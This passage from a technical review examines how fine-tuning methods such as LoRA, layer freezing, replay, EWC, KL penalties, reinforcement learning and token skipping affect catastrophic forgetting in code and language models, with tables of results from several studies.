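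Liu and colleagues made the strongest challenge to LoRA's advantage. Biderman and colleagues had compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at the learning rate where each learned best. Liu and colleagues compared them over a range of rates, because full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower rate. For every GPT-2 small model trained with LoRA, they found a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much. This held for training on code, mathematics or general instructions, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

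They report the same advantage for full fine-tuning in Llama-2-7B, but they tested that model only on MetaMathQA, a set of math problems. Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning preferable with that model and those problems, so the larger test doesn't overturn their result for code. The only contrary evidence on code comes from GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and forgetting there was measured as loss on web text.

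Comparisons on newer models also give mixed results. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and medicine, then measured general ability with tests of reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. The table gives changes in points after training on mathematics.

| Method | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: general | Llama: mathematics | Llama: general |
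|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 | +6.3 | −13.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | −3.6 | −16.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +9.6 | −12.1 | −2.7 | −15.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 | −1.7 | −15.8 |

On Llama, LoRA made the model worse at mathematics and reduced its general ability more than full fine-tuning did. On Qwen, rank-16 LoRA caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, with a much smaller gain in mathematics. However, each result comes from one run, and the LoRA variants all used the same learning rate. The gap between methods nearly disappeared when the models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning raised Qwen's scores by 12.3 points in mathematics and 1.7 in general ability, while LoRA raised them by 11.6 and 1.3.

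*PEFT-Arena* favours orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the original matrices instead of adding to them. But in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently across all their tests while staying competitive on the new task. They compared LoRA, orthogonal fine-tuning and four other methods, choosing a learning rate for each and training every version three times. Their tasks included coding, with 20,000 training examples for each of two models of about 7 and 8 billion weights. Methods that stayed closer to the structure of the original matrices did not reliably forget less. The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA is better than training all the weights.

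How much LoRA learns also depends on the model. In *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025), full fine-tuning gave the best coding scores in five of six cases for a DeepSeek model, while LoRA was better in 11 of 12 cases for LLaMA and Gemma2.

Two studies found opposite results on whether LoRA reduces forgetting when a model learns several tasks in sequence. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA addition into the model before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, apparently because each task added its own intruder dimensions. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning for BERT, a similar encoder. Yet the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5%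 against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned the tasks much less well.

At matched performance, LoRA therefore forgets less in some settings but not in all. A developer worried about forgetting should try several learning rates with either method and measure what the model loses, preferably on the kinds of code it will handle.

### A penalty on the weights that matter most

Ordinary LoRA lets all its added weights move freely. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add a penalty that restrains some more than others. Before fine-tuning, their method, LaLoRA, runs the model on a few batches of data that stand in for its pre-training data. It uses the squared gradient of each LoRA weight to estimate the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss on the old data would rise if that weight moved. Fine-tuning then minimises

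new-task loss + (λ/2) · Σ cᵢ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is a LoRA weight, μᵢ is its starting value and cᵢ is its estimated curvature. Moving a weight with a curvature of 100 costs a hundred times as much as moving one with a curvature of 1 by the same distance. The constant λ sets the overall strength. Since B starts at zero, the gradients for A are zero at that point, so in this simplest version the penalty should fall entirely on B.

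Sliwa and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics and measured forgetting with the same three general tests that Biderman and colleagues used. The "plain penalty" in the table treats all LoRA weights as equally important.

| Method | General tests (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, set to retain more | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set to learn more | 63.5 | 25.3 |
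| Plain penalty, set to retain more | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Plain penalty, set to learn more | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LaLoRA kept 4.0 more points of general accuracy than LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics, a difference within the variation between runs. Much of the gain in general accuracy doesn't require curvature, since a penalty without it kept 2.4 more points than LoRA with no loss in mathematics. Curvature helps most when the penalty is strong, because a strong penalty without it prevents the model from learning the new task.

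The stand-in data came from the same three datasets as the tests, which makes the task easier than protecting abilities the stand-in data doesn't cover. But estimating curvature from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on the other two datasets, so the protection carries over to some extent. The method needs extra memory for the curvature estimates and the starting weights, and the developer has to find a suitable λ. Sliwa and colleagues tried values from 1 to a million. They did not test the method on code, but a developer could try it with ordinary code from public repositories as the stand-in data.

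### Freezing the lower layers

Freezing whole layers is a surer way than LoRA to preserve what those layers learned in pre-training. If a model's embeddings and bottom nine layers are frozen, their output for any program, however unfamiliar, stays exactly as it was after pre-training. LoRA additions in those layers could change that output.

After finding that fine-tuning mostly changes the top two layers of a 12-layer code model, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) froze UniXcoder's embeddings and a varying number of its lower layers, then trained the rest. Their results for Python code search are averages over three runs.

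| Frozen layers | Trained weights (millions) | Training time (minutes) | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, embeddings also trained | 125.9 | 155 | 0.720 |
| Embeddings only | 85.0 | 127 | 0.727 |
| Bottom 5 | 49.6 | 35 | 0.726 |
| Bottom 8 | 28.4 | 36 | 0.723 |
| Bottom 9 | 21.3 | 25 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 11 | 7.1 | 19 | 0.694 |

Freezing up to eight layers slightly improved the results, and freezing nine barely lowered them. The other tasks showed a similar pattern. Much of the time saved came from fewer passes over the data. With five layers frozen, each pass took 32% less time, but the whole run took 77% less because it stopped after three passes instead of nine.

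These experiments tested the models only on familiar code and didn't measure how well they did on other tasks, so we can't tell whether freezing reduces failures on unfamiliar programs. It may help less than the guarantee suggests, because the lower layers changed little even when they weren't frozen. Information about a program's branching was most at risk, and it was easiest to read in the top layer, where freezing the layers below doesn't protect it. The upper layers could also stop using information that the frozen layers still supply.

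### When a developer wants the model to forget

LoRA models write more of the syntax elements missing from the fine-tuning data. Hajipour and colleagues consider this an advantage, but they warn that these models may also reproduce deprecated APIs, or harmful code that an attacker planted in the pre-training data. They did not measure how often either happens.

A company might replace every call to `new Integer(5)`, which Java has deprecated, with `Integer.valueOf(5)`. Its fine-tuning data would then lack the old form on purpose, just as they might lack `else` by accident. The data don't distinguish the two cases, so a method that preserves the model's use of `else` may well preserve its use of the deprecated call too.

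Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove old habits either. It may only suppress the old call, which could return after further training or when a prompt contains it. The company's data at least include the replacement, so the model can learn what to write instead. With either method, an automatic check that rejects deprecated calls would be a more reliable safeguard. The company could then choose the fine-tuning method by how well the model handles the code it is supposed to write.

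## Do replay, penalties on change or a model's own outputs reduce forgetting?

Developers can also change the data or the loss without restricting which weights are updated. They can mix in older examples, add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the model's original state, or train the model on its own answers.

These methods could help a fine-tuned model keep older abilities, such as writing ordinary Python. They could also help it do the new task well on inputs the fine-tuning data lacked, such as requests that need `else`. Most of the experiments measure only the first benefit. Keeping old abilities helps with the second only if forgetting causes the model's failures, and the evidence for that is weak. None of the experiments below removes one kind of program from the fine-tuning data and checks whether replay makes up for its absence.

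### Old examples or old weights

Replay mixes older data, or samples that stand in for it, into the later training:

loss = new-task loss + λ · loss on old examples.

The constant λ sets how much the old examples count. If some of them contain `else`, they raise the keyword's probability wherever it is correct, which counters the training pressure to lower it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data, as LaLoRA does for LoRA weights:

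loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is a weight's old value, and Fᵢ, its Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old outputs. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the old data. EWC therefore takes less computation than penalizing changes in the outputs directly, but the approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move further from their old values.

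Synaptic intelligence (SI) and RWalk are related penalties that measure a weight's importance differently. SI treats a weight as important if changing it during earlier training did much to lower the loss. RWalk combines a similar measure with the Fisher information.

### What the remedies cost on the newest APIs

Weyssow and colleagues tried all three methods on their five domains, each a set of Java APIs, which the model learned one after another. Their replay buffer held 200 examples, less than 0.2% of the 119,097 in the first four training sets. They also tried "cumulative" training, which reuses all past data in every round. The table shows the decoder's forgetting, averaged over the first four domains, and its score on Guava, the last domain. Negative forgetting means that a domain's scores rose after the round in which the model first learned it.

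| Method | Calls: forgetting (points) | Calls: Guava (%) | Whole usages: forgetting (points) | Whole usages: Guava (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.2 | 50.47 | 10.6 | 44.87 |
| EWC | 6.0 | 49.59 | 10.6 | 45.71 |
| SI | 2.7 | 48.16 | 5.0 | 43.14 |
| RWalk | 2.2 | 45.28 | 3.8 | 41.22 |
| Replay, 200 examples | 3.0 | 49.72 | 8.3 | 43.65 |
| Cumulative | −3.1 | 42.79 | −4.5 | 31.35 |

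EWC barely reduced the decoder's forgetting, and slightly increased it on calls. The penalty may have been too weak, since its results are so close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. EWC did little for the encoder either, lowering its forgetting on calls from 14.1 points to 12.5, while SI lowered it to 5.2.

The methods that reduced forgetting most generally led to lower scores on Guava. RWalk cut the decoder's forgetting by more than half, but its Guava scores were 5.2 and 3.7 points below those from ordinary fine-tuning. The small replay buffer offered a better trade-off on calls, where it reduced forgetting by 44% and lowered the Guava score by less than a point.

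Cumulative training scores best on forgetting partly because the model learned new domains slowly. The decoder wrote 30.71% of the Guava usages correctly before any fine-tuning and 31.35% at the end, so it learned almost nothing. If a model learns a domain badly in its own round, it can improve on that domain in later rounds, and the improvement counts as negative forgetting. Weyssow and colleagues suggest that the growing store of old data stopped the models from adapting. By the last round, Guava made up only about a tenth of the training data.

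As before, these figures concern knowledge from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, not from pre-training.

### When old data improves the new task

Replaying pre-training data can also help a model learn the new task, according to Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models with 150 million weights on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, instructions or code, keeping the total at 4 billion tokens. In some runs they mixed fresh web text into the second stage. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, where a value of 1.5 means that training without replay would need 1.5 times as much new-task data to reach the same loss.

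The best amount of replay gave an efficiency of up to 1.87, but only 1.09 for code. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 4.4 million tokens of code to match fine-tuning with replay on 4 million. The web text had been filtered to exclude code, and code tolerated less replay than the other two subjects.

Replay's gain for code rose to 1.53 times when Kotha and Liang trained both stages under a single learning-rate schedule without resetting the optimiser. But switching to that schedule had already improved efficiency for code by a factor of 9.92, so it mattered far more than replay. Most developers can't change how a public model was pre-trained, but they could get part of the benefit if its makers released a version saved before the final drop in the learning rate.

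Replay stopped helping when the first stage already contained 75% of the new data. It should therefore help less when a model is fine-tuned on ordinary Java, which it has probably seen in large amounts, than when it is taught a private language. In tests on models with 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. Kotha and Liang chose these tasks because such data were probably rare in pre-training. The tests used the kind of input the models had trained on, so the gains don't show better performance on unfamiliar inputs.

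### Replaying text the model generates itself

Most developers don't have the data their model was pre-trained on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead used text sampled from a frozen copy of the original model. When given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced, among other things, the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

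They used this text in two ways. One was to train the model to predict each sampled token, as in pre-training. The other was to penalise the KL divergence between the frozen and tuned models' probabilities at every position. For example, if the frozen model gives `else` a probability of 0.7 after an `if` block, a sampled text contains either `else` or another token there, so next-token training recovers the 0.7 only on average over many samples. The KL penalty uses the exact probability every time, which makes training less noisy.

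In one experiment, a model with 205 million weights trained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Each replay batch was a quarter the size of the new-task batch, with λ set to 10. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or generated, and next-token replay was only slightly worse. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

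The only experiment on code used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. The KL penalty removed almost all the forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from another model's pre-training set. But next-token training on the pre-training data from the other model caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forced the model to learn yet another distribution. Developers who replay public code in place of the original pre-training data could have the same problem, so a KL penalty seems safer.

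None of the three tests of old abilities involved code, so the model's Python may still have suffered.

Replay is also limited by how much a network can store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. They trained models of this size on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish with little loss of English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could learn Spanish only by losing some English. Some public models have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so small, heavily trained models may be hard to protect from forgetting even with good replay data.

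Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but only up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss without further reducing forgetting. Replay saved time by letting the models train at a high rate without the forgetting it normally causes. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a large code model.

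### Why might training on a model's own answers forget less?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful answers to the new task, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model on recorded answers, which may differ greatly from its own.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that adds up a list. The table shows what percentage of the time the model might give each of three kinds of answer, before training and after two kinds of training.

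| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers that use `sum` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop | 60 | 74.25 | 1 |
| Correct call to `sum` | 20 | 24.75 | 98 |
| Wrong program | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning has moved probability away from wrong programs and kept loops three times as common as calls to `sum`. Fine-tuning has nearly eliminated a perfectly good kind of answer. The KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the trained model π is

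KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y)),

summed over the answers y. It is 0.43 after reinforcement learning and 2.74 after fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that this quantity, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets. If so, developers could monitor forgetting without testing every old ability. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Reinforcement learning improved the new skills with almost no loss on six tests of older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial losses on the old ones. The only coding task was HumanEval, one of the six tests.

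The main evidence for the KL claim comes from a much smaller network, trained to tell even digits from odd ones and tested for forgetting on pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different labelings were correct. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. Weight changes multiplied by Fisher information, the quantity that EWC penalises, explained only 58% in the small network. That may be one reason EWC often reduces forgetting less than hoped.

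Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the small network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm. Their theorem supports this by showing that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the correct solution closest to the original model. However, the theorem measures distance with the two distributions swapped, as KL(π‖π₀).

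Larger models did not escape the problem. On the science questions, supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues offer a related explanation. They compare the model π with an ideal model π* that does both the old tasks and the new one well. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the forward divergence, KL(π*‖π), while reinforcement learning with its usual penalty for drifting lowers the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*).

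Take an ideal model that writes loops and calls to `sum` equally often, and a trained model that writes loops 99% of the time. The two divergences are

forward: 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61,

reverse: 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

The forward divergence penalises the missing calls to `sum` more heavily. One might therefore expect supervised fine-tuning to preserve more of the old behaviour.

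A simulation shows when this expectation fails. The ideal distribution had two humps on a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model had a single hump, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump while learning the new task under the forward divergence, and 0.70 under the reverse. When it started with two humps, it lost 0.12 under the forward divergence and almost nothing under the reverse. The reverse divergence moved one of the model's humps to the new task and left the other in place. Training with the forward divergence used only samples of the new task, so nothing in the data supported the old hump. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was further away.

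The experiments with real models are more persuasive than the two-humped curve, which is a very simple picture of a language model. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, but not on code. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles raised Llama-3.1-8B's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and slightly raised the other scores.

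Part of the loss may come from a change in how the model formats its answers. After supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles, the same model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A model that answered every request as if it were a puzzle would score that low even if it had kept its knowledge.

Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference to forgetting in most cases, and models trained with a simpler form of reinforcement learning also forgot little. Forgetting seems to depend on whether the training answers come from the model itself, but they have to be updated as the model changes. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data largely prevented it.

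They also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after a run with a divergence of only 3.0, while Llama-3.2-1B lost nothing after one with a divergence of 70.6. These runs used different tasks, and divergence may accumulate over longer answers, so the measure is probably more useful for comparing versions of a model trained on one task than for comparing across models and tasks. Reinforcement learning on code doesn't always prevent forgetting either, as the 21.3-point loss in PreciseCoder showed.

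### Skipping the tokens a model finds improbable

Reference answers often contain tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, left those tokens out of the loss. They skipped any token with a perplexity (one divided by its probability) above 2.5, which means a probability below 40%. This excluded about a fifth to a quarter of all tokens.

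Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B were fine-tuned with LoRA on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The table gives relative changes in percent on Python and four other tests, which cover mathematics, science and database queries.

| Training answers | Llama: Python | Llama: other tests | Gemma: Python | Gemma: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −2.23 | −34.71 | −21.76 | −38.19 |
| Reference answers, improbable tokens skipped | +3.20 | −0.16 | 0.00 | +0.42 |
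| Model's own correct answers | +1.55 | +3.09 | +5.70 | −8.10 |
| Reference answers rephrased by the model | −9.58 | −5.32 | −4.69 | −3.23 |

Skipping improbable tokens prevented almost all the forgetting. For Llama, this took under five minutes of computing, while generating and checking the model's own answers took 16.8 hours. Training on those answers caused far less forgetting here than in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The use of LoRA and different learning rates may explain the difference.

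But the models gained little or nothing on Python, and training on the reference answers made both of them worse at it, so a method in this experiment could do little more than prevent damage. A company usually fine-tunes a model to teach it something new, such as a private API, whose name the model would give a low probability. Skipping such improbable tokens in training would protect the model's old abilities, but it would also keep the model from learning what the company wanted to teach it.

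The method might still help with a keyword missing from the fine-tuning code. Suppose the model gives `else` a probability of 0.7 after an `if` block and `return` a probability of 0.2, and the company's code has `return`. Ordinary training would sharply lower the probability of `else` there. The method would skip `return` because its probability is below the 40% threshold, which would avoid that drop. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not test held-out syntax.

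### Adapting to shifted code

In a November 2026 study, Shi, Chen and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on ordinary data, trained them further on 80% of the shifted examples, and tested them on both ordinary code and the remaining 20%. "Transfer learning" here means plain further training. Replay added ordinary training examples with λ = 1. Each cell of the table gives the score on ordinary code, then the score on shifted code.

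| Model, task and shift | Before | Transfer learning | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, naming the Java problem, syntax (accuracy) | 93.59 / 81.52 | 93.51 / 81.97 | 93.55 / 82.07 | 93.65 / 82.43 |
| CodeBERT, naming the Java problem, tokens (accuracy) | 92.99 / 82.61 | 92.61 / 85.87 | 92.65 / 84.60 | 92.87 / 84.27 |
| CodeT5, Python search, tokens (MRR) | 64.42 / 34.01 | 81.25 / 71.56 | 81.26 / 71.60 | 81.22 / 71.49 |
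| CodeT5, short repairs, syntax (exact match) | 21.90 / 11.04 | 24.80 / 22.79 | 27.88 / 22.88 | 27.54 / 23.31 |
| CodeT5, Java to C#, then the reverse (exact match) | 64.30 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 41.00 | 0.00 / 41.00 | 35.20 / 34.50 |

Replay made a large difference only in translation. After learning to translate in the reverse direction, CodeT5 lost all its exact matches in the original direction with transfer learning or EWC, but kept more than half with replay. It learned the reverse direction slightly less well with replay, though the 6.5-point gap is only 13 of 200 test examples.

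The gains in search and repair are probably overstated. Because the shifted programs were rewrites of the ordinary test programs, the models apparently trained on rewritten versions of most of the ordinary test set, which would explain why MRR on ordinary code rose by nearly 17 points. The scores for shifted code also cover the full set before adaptation but only the remaining fifth afterwards. The smaller set may make search easier by leaving fewer wrong functions to rank. Comparisons among the three methods are fairer because all three appear to have used the same split.

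These results also depend on the developer having labelled examples of the shift. After training on them, the model has seen that kind of code, so the results don't measure how it would perform on unfamiliar code.

Shi, Chen and colleagues then guided replay by scoring each class of shifted examples on how much the model's representations changed, using alignment and three other measures. They treated classes with larger changes as harder and took more training examples from them, and took more validation examples from the easier classes. An automatic search tried different ways of weighting the measures and dividing the examples.

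In Python code search, RoBERTa's MRR on shifted code was 66.16% with guided replay and 57.40% with plain replay, while the two methods scored almost the same on ordinary code. The other four models also scored higher on search with guided replay. In repair, CodeT5's exact match on shifted code was higher with guided replay than with plain replay (24.08% against 23.31%), but PLBART's was lower (17.31% against 18.51%).

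However, the guided method was not scored on the same split as plain replay. Each trial had its own validation set, with more examples from the easier classes. A model that gets 80% of easy examples and 50% of hard ones right would score 65% on an even mixture but 72.5% on a set that is three-quarters easy. The search also chose its settings by their scores on these validation sets, which favours settings that did well by chance. Shi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the reported gains may be too high. A fair comparison would set aside one group of shifted programs before the search began and test both methods on it once.
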